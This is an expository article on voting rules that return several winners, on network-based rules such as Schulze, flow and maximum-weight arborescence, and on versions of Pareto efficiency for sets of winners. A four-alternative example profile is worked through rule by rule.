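# Pareto efficiency and monotonicity for voting rules that return several winners, and for rules based on pairwise networks

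## From ballots to a pairwise network

Social choice theory studies methods for turning the preferences of several people into one collective decision. Its standard problem is an election, in which a rule takes voters' ballots on a finite list of alternatives (candidates, policies, job applicants) and names a winner. Theorists judge such rules largely by axioms, which are precisely stated properties that a rule either has or lacks. The axiom of Pareto efficiency requires that a rule never elect an alternative if there is another that every voter prefers. Monotonicity requires that a winner never lose by gaining support.

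Pareto efficiency and monotonicity are easy to state for a rule that always returns one winner. Many rules sometimes return several, and each property then splits into conditions that are not equivalent. Many rules also use only the comparison between each pair of alternatives, not the full ballots, so proving or refuting one of these conditions for such a rule means working with a table of pairwise numbers.

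### Rules, and why they return ties

A preference profile is a list of rankings of the alternatives, one per voter. Rankings have no ties unless stated, and abcd is shorthand for the ranking with a first and d last. A single-winner rule, also called resolute, assigns one alternative to each profile. A social choice correspondence assigns each profile a non-empty set of alternatives, the tied winners. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, call the set-valued kind a "social choice function", but warn that other authors use that name only for rules with one winner.

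A voting rule must sometimes return several winners to satisfy two fairness conditions, anonymity and neutrality. Anonymity requires that the outcome stay the same when voters exchange ballots. Neutrality requires that renaming the alternatives on every ballot rename the winners in the same way. The smallest case in which a single winner violates one of these conditions, which *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states as a first example of an impossibility result, has two voters and two alternatives. One voter ranks a above b and the other ranks b above a. If the rule picks only a, then swapping the names a and b on both ballots must make b the winner, by neutrality. But swapping the names gives the same profile as exchanging the two ballots, so by anonymity the winner must still be a.

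The same thing happens with three voters who rank abc, bca and cab, the profile known as the Condorcet cycle. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives the same three ballots in a different order. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, calls the three alternatives "intrinsically symmetric". Nothing in the ballots distinguishes one from the others, so an anonymous and neutral rule has to return all three.

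Hervé Moulin showed that, with h voters and n alternatives, an efficient, anonymous and neutral single-winner rule exists if and only if gcd(h, n!) = 1, that is, if and only if no whole number from 2 to n divides h. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) starts from this theorem. No such rule exists for three voters and four alternatives, since gcd(3, 24) = 3. For example, adding d at the bottom of each ballot in the cycle gives abcd, bcad and cabd. Efficiency rules out d, and anonymity and neutrality then force a tie among a, b and c.

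That argument depends on efficiency. Without it the condition is weaker. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) proves that an anonymous and neutral single-winner rule exists exactly when n cannot be written as a sum of divisors of h that are greater than 1. With three voters and four alternatives, the only such divisor is 3, and 4 is not a sum of threes, so a rule exists. On the profile abcd, bcad, cabd, however, any such rule must elect d, because d is the only alternative that the profile's symmetry leaves in place, even though every voter ranks it last.

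In practice, people who need one winner break ties by some means outside the ballots. They can fix a ranking of the alternatives in advance, which violates neutrality, or let a designated voter decide, which violates anonymity. Most familiar rules need such a tie-breaker. Bubboloni and Gori note that the Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and minimax correspondences avoid ties on all profiles only when there are two alternatives and an odd number of voters.

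Once ties are allowed, anonymity and neutrality are very easy to satisfy. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) points out that the rule that always returns every alternative satisfies both. That rule is useless, and excluding rules like it requires properties that link the outcome to what the voters want.

### Efficiency and monotonicity with one winner

Alternative x Pareto-dominates y when every voter ranks x above y. A single-winner rule is Pareto efficient if it never elects a dominated alternative. This property is desirable because if y won although x dominated it, every voter would prefer to switch to x.

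A single-winner rule is monotonic if a winner that improves from one profile to another still wins. In *The maximum-weight arborescence network solution*, Gori (2026) defines x as improving when, on each ballot, every alternative that was below x stays below it and the order of the other alternatives is unchanged. So x can only move up or stay where it is. People want monotonicity because a voter who moves the winner up is giving it more support, which should not make it lose.

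Popular rules do violate it. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and passes its ballots on to the next choice. Brandt and colleagues give a case with 17 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | abc |
| 4 | bca |
| 5 | cab |
| 2 | bac |

Alternative a has 6 first places, b has 6 and c has 5. Alternative c is eliminated, its five ballots pass to a, and a wins 11 to 6. If the two bac voters move a to the top, the first places become 8, 4 and 5. Now b is eliminated, its four remaining ballots pass to c, and c beats a by 9 to 8. So a loses because two voters ranked it higher. If they change their ballots one at a time, b and c tie for elimination after the first change, and the tie-break determines which change makes a lose.

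These definitions assume a single winner. When a rule returns several, it is not obvious what it should guarantee a winner that improves, or what should happen to the alternatives tied with that winner.

### Building the network of profile P

In profile P, three voters rank the alternatives abcd, cdab and dabc. The capacity from x to y, written c(x,y), is the number of voters who rank x above y. All three voters rank a above b, so c(a,b) = 3 and c(b,a) = 0. The first and third voters rank a above c, and the second ranks c above a, so c(a,c) = 2 and c(c,a) = 1. Only the first voter ranks a above d, so c(a,d) = 1 and c(d,a) = 2. The table shows the capacities for all pairs, with c(x,y) in row x and column y.

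| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **b** | 0 | – | 2 | 1 |
| **c** | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| **d** | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |

A network is a set of alternatives together with such a number for every ordered pair. The network built from ballots is the profile network, which Gori calls the weighted majority digraph. A network solution is a rule that picks a non-empty set of alternatives from every network. Applying a network solution to profile networks gives a social choice correspondence.

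The majority digraph is a coarser representation that keeps only who beats whom. It has an arc from x to y when more voters prefer x to y than y to x. For P, the arcs are a→b, a→c, b→c, c→d, d→a and d→b. They contain the cycle a→b→c→d→a, so every alternative loses to at least one other.

Profile P is a useful test case because b is on this cycle even though a dominates b. Suppose a committee compares alternatives by majority vote, with each winner meeting the next alternative on the agenda a, d, c, b. Then d beats a, c beats d, and b beats c. The committee chooses b, even though all three members prefer a. Each vote followed the majority's true preference, but a was eliminated before b was considered.

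### What the network leaves out

The profile network omits the voters' names, which no anonymous rule needs. It also omits how pairwise preferences combine into ballots. Two voters with ballots abc and cba produce a network in which every capacity is 1, and so do two voters with ballots acb and bca. Plurality, which counts only first places, returns a and c in the first case and a and b in the second, so the network does not always determine the plurality winners. Some networks do determine the ballots. For example, P is the only three-voter profile with its network, up to the names of the voters.

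One way to judge whether a rule should ignore this information and use only the margins, the differences c(x,y) − c(y,x), is to look at the conditions it must then satisfy. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) proves that, for ballots without ties, a rule depends only on margins exactly when it satisfies two conditions. Under Neutral Reversal, adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings does not change the result. Under Preferential Equality, if two voters both rank x immediately above y, swapping x and y on either voter's ballot gives the same result.

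Instant runoff fails the second condition. In their example, 37% of voters rank a Democrat D first, a moderate Republican M second and a more extreme Republican R third (DMR). Another 3% rank DRM, 32% rank RMD and 28% rank MRD. Instant runoff elects R, because M has the fewest first places and is eliminated first. If the 3% who rank DRM switch to DMR, R still wins. If instead 3% of voters switch from RMD to MRD, R falls to 29% of first places and is eliminated first, and M wins. Both switches change the pairwise numbers in the same way, by moving 3% of voters from preferring R over M to preferring M over R.

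That looks like unequal treatment of voters, and it is the best argument for working with pairwise numbers. The argument depends on the assumption that a swap at the top of a ballot means no more than a swap further down. Ding and colleagues concede that there would be reason to treat the two swaps differently if we knew that voters feel strongly about their first choice, or rank the lower places almost at random. Without such knowledge, the case for treating them equally seems good.

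Going from the network to margins, or to the majority digraph, also loses information about dominance, which matters directly for efficiency. With n voters, x dominates y exactly when c(x,y) = n, so the profile network shows which alternatives are dominated. Suppose we add to P two voters with opposite rankings, abcd and dcba. The margins are still 3 for a over b and 1 along each of the other arcs, so the majority digraph is also unchanged. But now c(a,b) = 4 and c(b,a) = 1, so a no longer dominates b. A rule that uses only margins or only arcs chooses the same winners in both profiles. If it is efficient, it must reject b in P, and therefore also in the larger profile, where one of the five voters prefers b to a.

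Peter Fishburn's 1977 classification sorts correspondences by how much of this information they need. A C1 rule needs only the majority digraph. One example is Copeland's rule, which scores an alternative by its pairwise wins minus its losses. A C2 rule needs the capacities. Borda's rule is C2 because an alternative's Borda score is the sum of its row in the table. All other rules, including plurality, are C3. The classes do not simply rank rules by the total information they need, though. Brandt and colleagues object to the idea that Borda needs less information than plurality, which uses only the top line of each ballot.

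Fishburn's definition of C2 excluded the C1 rules, but much of the later literature includes them, as Ding and colleagues remark. The broader definition is more convenient for proofs, because any result about all functions of the profile network then also covers Copeland's rule.

### Which networks come from ballots, and which do not

Every majority digraph one can draw comes from some profile. David McGarvey proved this in 1953 by showing how to construct the profile. For each arc x→y, he added two voters. One ranks x first, y second and the rest in some order, and the other ranks the rest in the opposite order, then x, then y. Both rank x above y, and they cancel out on every other pair. This construction uses twelve voters for the six arcs of P's digraph, although P itself has only three. Bernard Debord proved in 1987 that a table of whole-number margins comes from some profile if and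 only if the margins are all even or all odd. One can therefore look for a counterexample by choosing suitable margins first and constructing the ballots later.

Capacities are more restricted. In a profile network, each voter adds 1 to exactly one of c(x,y) and c(y,x), so the two sum to n for every pair. A network is balanced if this sum is the same for all pairs. Every profile network is balanced, but a balanced network need not come from n ballots. For example, three voters cannot produce c(a,b) = c(b,c) = c(c,a) = 3, since each would have to rank a above b, b above c and c above a. Nine voters, three for each ballot of the Condorcet cycle, can produce the same margins of 3, with each majority 6 to 3.

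Networks also arise where nobody votes. In sport, c(x,y) can be the number of times team x beat team y. *The flow network method* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2016) describes the top Italian basketball league, in which each of 16 teams meets every other team twice. At the end of the season the network is balanced, with c(x,y) + c(y,x) = 2 for every pair. Halfway through it usually is not, because some pairs have met more often than others. The paper also gives an example of a small competition in which A and B have played once and C and D have played four times.

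Decisions with several criteria also give networks. Gori suggests giving each criterion a weight and letting c(x,y) be the total weight of the criteria on which x is at least as good as y. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, and x is better than y on the first two criteria and equal on the third, then c(x,y) = 10 and c(y,x) = 2. These sum to 12, whereas a pair with no equal scores sums to 10, so a single tie on one criterion can unbalance the network.

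Ballots with ties or gaps have a similar effect, since a voter who is indifferent between x and y adds to neither count. The choice of how to measure a defeat can then decide an election. Ding and colleagues recomputed the 2007 council election in the Govan ward of Glasgow with the minimax rule, which picks the alternative whose worst defeat is mildest. Dornan wins if defeats are measured by margins, and Flanagan wins if they are measured by the votes on the winning side.

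## Computing the winners: the main network rules

The simplest network rules evaluate an alternative by its own row of the capacity table. Others also count indirect support, so if x does well against z and z does well against y, that is some evidence for x over y. On profile P, these rules return anything from one winner to all four alternatives, depending on the rule.

### Rules that score each alternative

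The outdegree of x is the sum of its row, and the outdegree rule picks the alternatives with the highest sum. In P the outdegrees of a, b, c and d are 6, 3, 4 and 5, so a wins alone. On ballots this is Borda's rule. The usual description of Borda gives an alternative one point for every alternative below it on each ballot, which counts the same pairs. (Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly drops the alternative with the lowest Borda score, starts from these totals too.)

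The net-outdegree of x is its row sum minus its column sum. In P the values are 3, −3, −1 and 1, so a wins again. With n voters and m alternatives, an alternative's row and column sums add up to n(m − 1), which is 9 in P. Net-outdegree is therefore twice the outdegree minus 9, so the outdegree and net-outdegree rules agree. They can differ only on unbalanced networks. *Comparison games and ranking of players* (2026) describes net-outdegree as fundamental to axiomatic treatments of network rules, Borda and approval voting. Bubboloni and Gori call net-outdegree the Copeland method, but most authors keep that name for a rule on the majority digraph.

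The maximin rule, or Simpson's rule, scores an alternative by the smallest number in its row. The scores in P are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so a, c and d tie. On ballots this is the minimax rule that split the Govan election, since an alternative's smallest row entry comes from its worst defeat. Maximin uses only that comparison, so c can tie with a despite a much lower Borda score.

Borda and maximin also differ in how they treat a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. Suppose three voters rank abc and two rank bca. Then a beats both b and c by 3 to 2. Maximin elects a, but Borda elects b, with 7 points to a's 6. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects only the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. All the rules in this section are Condorcet-consistent except outdegree, net-outdegree and the flow rule.

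### Rules that use only the majority digraph

Copeland's rule, which scores by wins minus losses, elects a and d on P. Each has two wins and one loss, while b and c each have one win and two losses.

The top cycle, or Smith set, is the smallest non-empty set whose members all beat every alternative outside it. When no pair ties, it consists of the alternatives that can reach every other alternative by following arcs. In P, the cycle a→b→c→d→a puts all four alternatives in the top cycle, even b, which is dominated.

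The uncovered set is stricter. It removes every alternative that another one covers, where x covers y if x beats y and everything that y beats. In P, a covers b, because a beats b and b's only victory is over c, which a also beats. No other alternative is covered. For example, d beats a but does not cover it, because a beats c and d does not. The uncovered set is therefore a, c and d.

When no pair ties, an equivalent test is whether an alternative can reach every other alternative in at most two steps. Alternative a reaches d through c. Alternative b needs three steps to reach a, through c and d, so it fails. When some pairs tie, authors use several versions of covering that can give different sets, so they should state which version a proof uses.

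When no pair is tied, all Copeland winners are in the uncovered set, and the uncovered set lies inside the top cycle. If x covers y, then x beats y and everything y beats, so x has at least one more win than y. A Copeland winner has the most wins, so nothing covers it. Every member of the top cycle covers every alternative outside it, so every uncovered alternative is in the top cycle.

### Schulze's strongest paths

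Markus Schulze's 1997 rule takes account of indirect comparisons and their size. The Debian Project and some Wikimedia-related elections have used it. A path from x to y is a sequence of distinct alternatives that starts at x and ends at y, and its strength is the smallest capacity along it. Let s(x,y) be the strength of the strongest path from x to y. Then x wins if s(x,y) ≥ s(y,x) for every other y.

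In P, every arc on the cycle a→b→c→d→a has a capacity of at least 2, so every alternative has a path of strength at least 2 to every other. The only arc with a higher capacity is a→b, with 3, so s(a,b) = 3 and all the other strengths are 2. The two directions differ in strength only for a and b, so b loses and the winners are a, c and d. Although d beats a directly, it gains no advantage, because a has an equally strong path back to d through c.

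Goto, Nakada and Fujishige (2026), in *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set*, prove that elimination also finds these winners. The method starts with all arcs of positive capacity and discards any alternative x if some other alternative y can reach x but x cannot reach y. It then deletes the arcs with the smallest remaining capacity, discards again, and repeats until no arcs are left. On P, the initial check discards nothing. Deleting the five arcs of capacity 1 leaves the cycle intact, so all the alternatives remain. Deleting the five arcs of capacity 2 leaves only a→b, so a can reach b but b cannot reach a, and the method discards b.

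Goto and his coauthors also restate that when voters rank all the alternatives without ties, the Schulze winners are the same whether one measures arcs by votes or by margins.

### The flow rule

The flow rule counts paths from x to y, whereas Schulze's rule uses only the best one. Each unit of capacity is treated as a separate link, so c(a,c) = 2 gives two links from a to c. The flow from x to y, written φ(x,y), is the largest number of arc-disjoint paths from x to y, meaning paths that share no link. Alternative x wins if φ(x,y) ≥ φ(y,x) for every other alternative y.

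Take a and d in P. There are four paths from a to d. One goes directly. Two go through c, since there are two links from a to c and two from c to d. Only one goes through b, because there is only one link from b to d. A fifth path is impossible because every path must end with a link into d, and there are only 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 such links.

A cut from x to y is a set S of alternatives that contains x but not y, and its capacity is the total capacity of the arcs leaving S. Every path from x to y has to leave S, so the flow from x to y cannot exceed the capacity of any cut. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, some cut has a capacity equal to the maximum flow. A collection of arc-disjoint paths and a cut whose capacity equals the number of paths are therefore enough to prove the value of the maximum flow. For a and d, the cut {a, b, c} shows that a fifth path is impossible.

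In the other direction, d has two direct links to a and one path through c. The links into a number 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, so φ(d,a) = 3. The flow rule places a ahead of d by 4 to 3, although d beats a in a direct vote. The full table for P has φ(x,y) in row x and column y:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **b** | 3 | – | 3 | 3 |
| **c** | 3 | 4 | – | 4 |
| **d** | 3 | 5 | 5 | – |

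Alternative a is ahead in all three of its comparisons and is the only winner.

A. A. Gvozdik proposed this rule in 1987 for balanced networks, and A. R. Belkin and Gvozdik extended it to all networks in 1989. Both papers appeared only in Russian and had little influence. Bubboloni and Gori rediscovered the method and published a detailed study of it in 2018. They argue that in many contexts it is better to consider all the routes from x to y than only the strongest one, as Schulze does. The same comparisons can also be used to select committees of a fixed size.

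### Why the flow rule always has a winner

Majority comparisons can leave every alternative losing to another, as they do in P. The flow rule needs a proof that its own comparisons cannot do the same. The key is an inequality that Ralph Gomory and T. C. Hu published in 1961. For any three alternatives,

φ(x,z) ≥ min{φ(x,y), φ(y,z)}.

To prove the inequality, take a cut S from x to z whose capacity equals φ(x,z). If y is in S, then S is also a cut from y to z, so φ(y,z) is at most φ(x,z). If y is not in S, then S is a cut from x to y, so φ(x,y) is at most φ(x,z).

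Now write x ≻ y when φ(x,y) > φ(y,x), and suppose that x ≻ y and y ≻ z. Assume also that φ(x,y) ≥ φ(y,z); the opposite case is similar. The argument that x ≻ z has three steps:

1. By the inequality, φ(x,z) ≥ φ(y,z), and φ(y,z) > φ(z,y) because y ≻ z.
2. Going from z to y by way of x, the inequality gives φ(z,y) ≥ min{φ(z,x), φ(x,y)}. But φ(x,y) ≥ φ(y,z) > φ(z,y), so the smaller of the two must be φ(z,x). Hence φ(z,y) ≥ φ(z,x).
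3. Together, φ(x,z) > φ(z,y) ≥ φ(z,x).

So the strict comparison ≻ is transitive, and a winner must therefore exist. From any alternative, we can move to one that is strictly ahead of it, if there is one, and repeat. Transitivity prevents a return to an earlier alternative, and there are finitely many alternatives, so the process stops at one that nothing is strictly ahead of.

Bubboloni and Gori call the whole relation quasi-transitive, because its ties need not be transitive. For example, suppose the only alternatives are x, y and z, and the only positive capacity is c(x,y) = 1. Then z ties with both x and y, but x is ahead of y, so the winners are x and z.

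Schulze's strengths satisfy the same inequality. Joining a strongest path from x to y to a strongest path from y to z gives a route from x to z whose weakest arc is at least as strong as the weaker of the two paths. If the route visits an alternative twice, cutting out the loop does not weaken the route. The three steps above then show that Schulze's rule also always has a winner.

### On ballots, the flow rule is Borda's rule

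The flow table for P contains a pattern. The difference between φ(a,d) and φ(d,a) is 1, and so is the difference between the Borda scores of a and d. For a and b both differences are 3. Gvozdik stated without proof that this happens on every balanced network, and Bubboloni and Gori supply the proof. Writing o(x) for the outdegree of x, the identity is

φ(x,y) − φ(y,x) = o(x) − o(y).

Take a cut S from x to y whose capacity equals φ(x,y), and replace x by y in it. The new set T is a cut from y to x, so its capacity is at least φ(y,x). The difference φ(x,y) − φ(y,x) is therefore at least the capacity of S minus the capacity of T. Arcs that involve neither x nor y contribute the same amount to both and cancel. What remains is the sum of

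- c(x,y) − c(y,x),
- c(x,v) − c(y,v) for each v outside S other than y,
- c(u,y) − c(u,x) for each u inside S other than x.

In a balanced network, c(u,y) = k − c(y,u) and c(u,x) = k − c(x,u) for the same constant k, so the last of these terms equals c(x,u) − c(y,u) and the sum is o(x) − o(y). The flow difference is therefore at least the outdegree difference. Exchanging x and y gives the opposite inequality, so the two differences are equal.

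Every profile network is balanced, so on complete rankings the flow rule selects the Borda winners. Like Borda, it can therefore fail to elect the Condorcet winner. In the earlier profile, where three voters rank abc and two rank bca, b wins even though a is the Condorcet winner. The flow from a to b is 3, while the flow from b to a is 4, made up of two direct links and two paths through c. But the same two voters supply both the links from b to a and the links from c to a, so treating arc-disjoint paths as separate pieces of evidence counts these voters twice. This weakens the case for preferring the flow rule to Schulze's on ballots. The objection does not apply in sport, where each link stands for a different match.

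One can also apply the flow rule to the majority digraph by giving each arc capacity 1. *A solution for abstract decision problems based on maximum flow value* (Gori, 2023) shows that with an odd number of voters this is Copeland's rule. This follows from the identity, because the digraph is then a balanced network in which each alternative's outdegree is its number of wins. With an even number of voters, some pairs may tie, so the digraph may not be balanced and the two rules can differ.

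### The maximum-weight arborescence rule

In September 2026 Gori introduced a rule based on directed trees called arborescences. Each arborescence has one alternative as its root. No arc enters the root, exactly one arc enters every other alternative, and the root has a path to each of them. The weight of an arborescence is the sum of the capacities of its arcs. The rule elects the roots of the heaviest arborescences in the network.

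For P, the heaviest arc into b has capacity 3, and the heaviest arc into each of a, c and d has capacity 2. An arborescence uses one arc into every alternative except its root, so its weight is at most 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 if the root is b and at most 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 otherwise. Removing the arc into the root from the cycle a→b→c→d→a attains the bound in each case. For root c, for instance, this leaves c→d→a→b. The winners are therefore a, c and d. Alternative b loses because a tree with root b cannot include the arc a→b, the only unanimous comparison.

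Gori places the rule between two older ones that also elect the root of a heaviest graph. The outdegree rule allows only stars, graphs whose only arcs run from the root to each other alternative. Kemeny's rule allows only complete rankings, in which each alternative has an arc to everything below it. In P the heaviest ranking is dabc, with weight 12, so Kemeny's rule elects d alone, while the outdegree rule elects a alone.

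Adding the same number to every capacity does not change the arborescence winners, because every arborescence on m alternatives has m − 1 arcs, so all the weights change by the same amount. Multiplying every capacity by a positive number does not change the winners either. Each margin is twice the number of votes, minus n, so votes and margins give the same winners.

Gori proves that the arborescence rule elects the same winners as maximin and Schulze when there are three alternatives and the rankings are complete. With four alternatives, it can differ from them. In Gori's example with 32 voters, the best trees rooted at the four alternatives have weights 58, 59, 60 and 57, so the arborescence rule elects the third alternative, while maximin and Schulze both elect the first.

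The arborescence and Schulze rules agree on any network whose capacities are all 0 or 1. If no pair ties and each arc of the majority digraph has capacity 1, both return the top cycle. They can be seen as extending the top cycle to account for the size of majorities, much as the flow rule extends Copeland. On P, this extra information allows them to reject b.

### River, and other recent rules built on margins

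The River method also elects the root of an arborescence, but builds the tree differently. *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) defines it as a procedure that goes through the majority arcs from largest margin to smallest, adding each one unless it would close a cycle or give an alternative a second incoming arc. Without the limit on incoming arcs, the procedure is Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. Jobst Heitzig first described River in a mailing-list post in 2004, and a version of the paper appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026.

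Because River adds arcs one at a time, it can miss the heaviest tree. Gori gives a profile with 23 voters on which the two rules disagree. With the alternatives renamed e, f, g and h, its ballots are:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | eghf |
| 1 | ehgf |
| 2 | fehg |
| 4 | gfeh |
| 5 | hfge |
| 4 | hgfe |

The majority arcs, from largest to smallest, are h→f (17 votes to 6), g→f (16 to 7), f→e (15 to 8), e→h (14 to 9), g→e (13 to 10) and h→g (12 to 11). River adds h→f, then rejects g→f because f already has an incoming arc. It adds f→e, rejects e→h because it would close a cycle, rejects g→e because e already has an incoming arc, and adds h→g. The root is h, and the tree weighs 17 + 15 + 12 = 44. The tree g→f→e→h weighs 16 + 15 + 14 = 45, so the arborescence rule elects g. River's first choice, h→f, had one more vote than g→f, but it excluded e→h and left h→g as the only arc that could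 complete the tree.

Choosing the heaviest arc into each alternative may not give a heaviest tree, because those arcs can form a cycle. For root g in this example, they are h→f, f→e and e→h, which form a cycle that g cannot reach. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm treats such a cycle as a single alternative and finds the way to enter it that loses the least weight. Replacing h→f by g→f loses one vote, replacing f→e by g→e loses two, and replacing e→h by g→h loses three. The algorithm chooses g→f and obtains the tree of weight 45.

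River and Ranked Pairs need a way to order arcs with equal margins. A fixed order would give one winner but violate neutrality. Parallel-universe tiebreaking preserves neutrality by returning every alternative that wins under at least one order. In P, the arc a→b comes first, with margin 3, and the other five majority arcs tie at 1. Alternative b therefore never wins, but a, c and d each win under some order, so both rules return all three with this tiebreaking.

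Both rules refine Split Cycle, which Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit published in 2023. Split Cycle elects x if, for every y that beats x, a path of majority arcs leads from x back to y with every margin at least as large as y's margin over x. In P the winners are again a, c and d. Alternative b is excluded because it loses to a by a margin of 3, and the arcs on its path back to a have a margin of only 1. Holliday and Pacuit's Stable Voting narrows the Split Cycle winners further by recursion. It elects the Split Cycle winner x with the largest margin over some y such that x would win under Stable Voting if y withdrew.

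### The winners on P, and the cost of finding them

The table shows each rule's winners on P and, for rules that use scores, the score of each alternative. An alternative's Kemeny score is the weight of the heaviest ranking with that alternative on top. "Polynomial" means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of alternatives.

| Rule | Scores of a, b, c, d | Winners | Computing cost |
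|---|---|---|---|
| Outdegree (Borda) | 6, 3, 4, 5 | a | polynomial |
| Net-outdegree | 3, −3, −1, 1 | a | polynomial |
| Flow | – | a | polynomial |
| Copeland | 1, −1, −1, 1 | a, d | polynomial |
| Maximin (Simpson) | 1, 0, 1, 1 | a, c, d | polynomial |
| Uncovered set | – | a, c, d | polynomial |
| Schulze | – | a, c, d | polynomial |
| Arborescence | 7, 6, 7, 7 | a, c, d | polynomial |
| River, all tie-breaks | – | a, c, d | polynomial |
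| Ranked Pairs, all tie-breaks | – | a, c, d | NP-complete |
| Top cycle | – | a, b, c, d | polynomial |
| Kemeny | 11, 8, 11, 12 | d | NP-hard |

For Schulze, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds all the strongest paths in time proportional to m³, where m is the number of alternatives. According to Goto and colleagues, the fastest known algorithm for finding only the winners has an expected running time of order m² log⁴ m. On a general network, the flow rule needs a maximum-flow computation for each ordered pair of alternatives. On a profile network, the rule is identical to Borda, so adding up the rows is enough.

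Kemeny's rule is NP-hard to compute, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists unless P = NP. This hardly matters with four alternatives, since there are only 24 rankings to check, but with twenty there are more than two quintillion, too many to check one by one.

Small differences between definitions can greatly change how hard it is to compute the winners. With a fixed order for tied arcs, Ranked Pairs is easy to compute, but deciding whether an alternative wins under some order is NP-complete. Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2025), in *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, show that the same question for River has a polynomial algorithm. The algorithm relies on River's condition that each alternative receives at most one incoming arc. Once an alternative is certain to have an incoming arc under every order, the algorithm can reject all weaker arcs into it, so it can follow all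 the orders in a single pass. Stable Voting is harder still by the usual classification. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) proves that finding its winner is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Many of the ties in the table come from having only three voters, which makes equal margins hard to avoid. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) notes that all the margins differ in almost every large political election. When all the margins differ, Schulze, Ranked Pairs, River and Stable Voting each return a single winner. The top cycle, the uncovered set and Copeland can still return several, however many people vote, because they don't use the size of the majorities. For example, if there are only three alternatives and they beat one another in a cycle, each of these rules returns all three.

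## Choosing a version of Pareto efficiency for a set of winners

On profile P, the top cycle returns all four alternatives, although every voter ranks a above b. Whether this violates Pareto efficiency depends on what efficiency requires of a set. There are four natural requirements:

1. Exclusion: no winner is Pareto-dominated.
2. Presence: at least one winner is undominated.
3. Inclusion: if x dominates y and y wins, then x wins too.
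4. Set efficiency: there is no other set that every voter prefers to the set of winners.

Most authors, including Brandt and colleagues, mean exclusion when they call a correspondence Pareto efficient. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2014), in *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting*, call exclusion strong Pareto consistency and inclusion weak Pareto consistency. A full definition of set efficiency must also specify how a voter who ranks alternatives compares sets of them.

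### Exclusion, inclusion and presence

If there is only one winner, the first three requirements are equivalent. For larger sets, exclusion implies inclusion, because inclusion can fail only when a dominated alternative wins, and exclusion rules that out.

Inclusion implies presence. If a winner y is undominated, presence holds. Otherwise, some undominated alternative x dominates y, because dominance is transitive. By inclusion, x also wins, so presence holds again.

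Neither implication can be reversed. In P, a dominates b, and there is no other dominance. The set {a, b} satisfies inclusion but not exclusion. The set {b, c} satisfies presence, because c is undominated, but not inclusion, because a is missing.

Inclusion and presence are both weak, because the rule that always returns every alternative satisfies them. That rule violates exclusion, which requires x to be the only winner whenever every voter ranks x first.

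### Three ways to compare sets

A preference extension derives comparisons between sets from a voter's ranking of alternatives. Brandt and Brill define three well-known extensions in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions*. Suppose a voter ranks a first, b second and c third.

Jerry Kelly's 1977 extension ranks X above a different set Y if every member of X is at least as good as every member of Y. The voter therefore prefers {a} to {b, c}. The extension does not rank {a, b} against {a, b, c}, because whoever breaks the tie might pick b from the smaller set and a from the larger one.

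Peter Fishburn's extension ranks X above Y if everything that is only in X is at least as good as everything in Y, and everything in X is at least as good as everything that is only in Y. Under this extension, a voter who ranks a first, b second and c third prefers {a, b} to {a, b, c}. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) motivates this with a chairperson who breaks ties by a fixed ranking that the voters do not know. If the chair would pick a or b from the larger set, the chair would pick the same alternative from the smaller one. If the chair would pick c from the larger set, the voter gains from the smaller one. Fishburn's extension does not rank {a, b} against {a, c}, because a chair who ranks b first, a second and c third would pick b from the first set and the voter's favorite, a, from the second.

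Peter Gärdenfors's extension agrees with Fishburn's when one set contains the other. Otherwise it ignores shared members and compares the rest, so a voter who ranks b above c prefers {a, b} to {a, c}. Brandt and Brill know of no interpretation of this extension in terms of lotteries, and an example shows why. A voter who ranks wxyz prefers {w, x, y} to {w, z} under Gärdenfors's extension, since x and y are both better than z. But if a fair lottery breaks the tie, w has a 1/3 chance of winning in the first set and 1/2 in the second, so a voter who cares mostly about w would prefer the second.

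None of the three extensions ranks {a, c} against {b}. That comparison depends on how much risk the voter will accept.

The names of these principles are not standard. Endriss (2020), in *Set Preferences*, attributes the principle with the unknown chair to Gärdenfors and warns that others attribute it to Fishburn, so a proof should include the definition it uses.

### Where set efficiency fits

Fishburn's extension makes every comparison that Kelly's does, and Gärdenfors's makes every comparison that Fishburn's does. When an extension makes more comparisons, voters can agree more often that another set is better. Set efficiency under Gärdenfors's extension therefore implies set efficiency under Fishburn's, which implies set efficiency under Kelly's.

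Exclusion implies all three. Suppose every voter prefers X to the winning set Y. Each definition then requires every voter to rank some x in X above some y in Y, so x dominates y and exclusion fails.

Under Gärdenfors, set efficiency also implies inclusion. Suppose x dominates y, and y wins but x does not. Replace y by x in the winning set. The two sets differ only in x and y, and every voter ranks x above y, so every voter prefers the new set. The full picture is:

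- exclusion ⇒ set efficiency (Gärdenfors) ⇒ inclusion ⇒ presence
- set efficiency (Gärdenfors) ⇒ set efficiency (Fishburn) ⇒ set efficiency (Kelly)

The table shows which requirements various sets of winners would meet on P.

| Winners on P | Exclusion | Inclusion | Presence | Kelly | Fishburn | Gärdenfors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, d | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a, b, c, d | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
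| a, b | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
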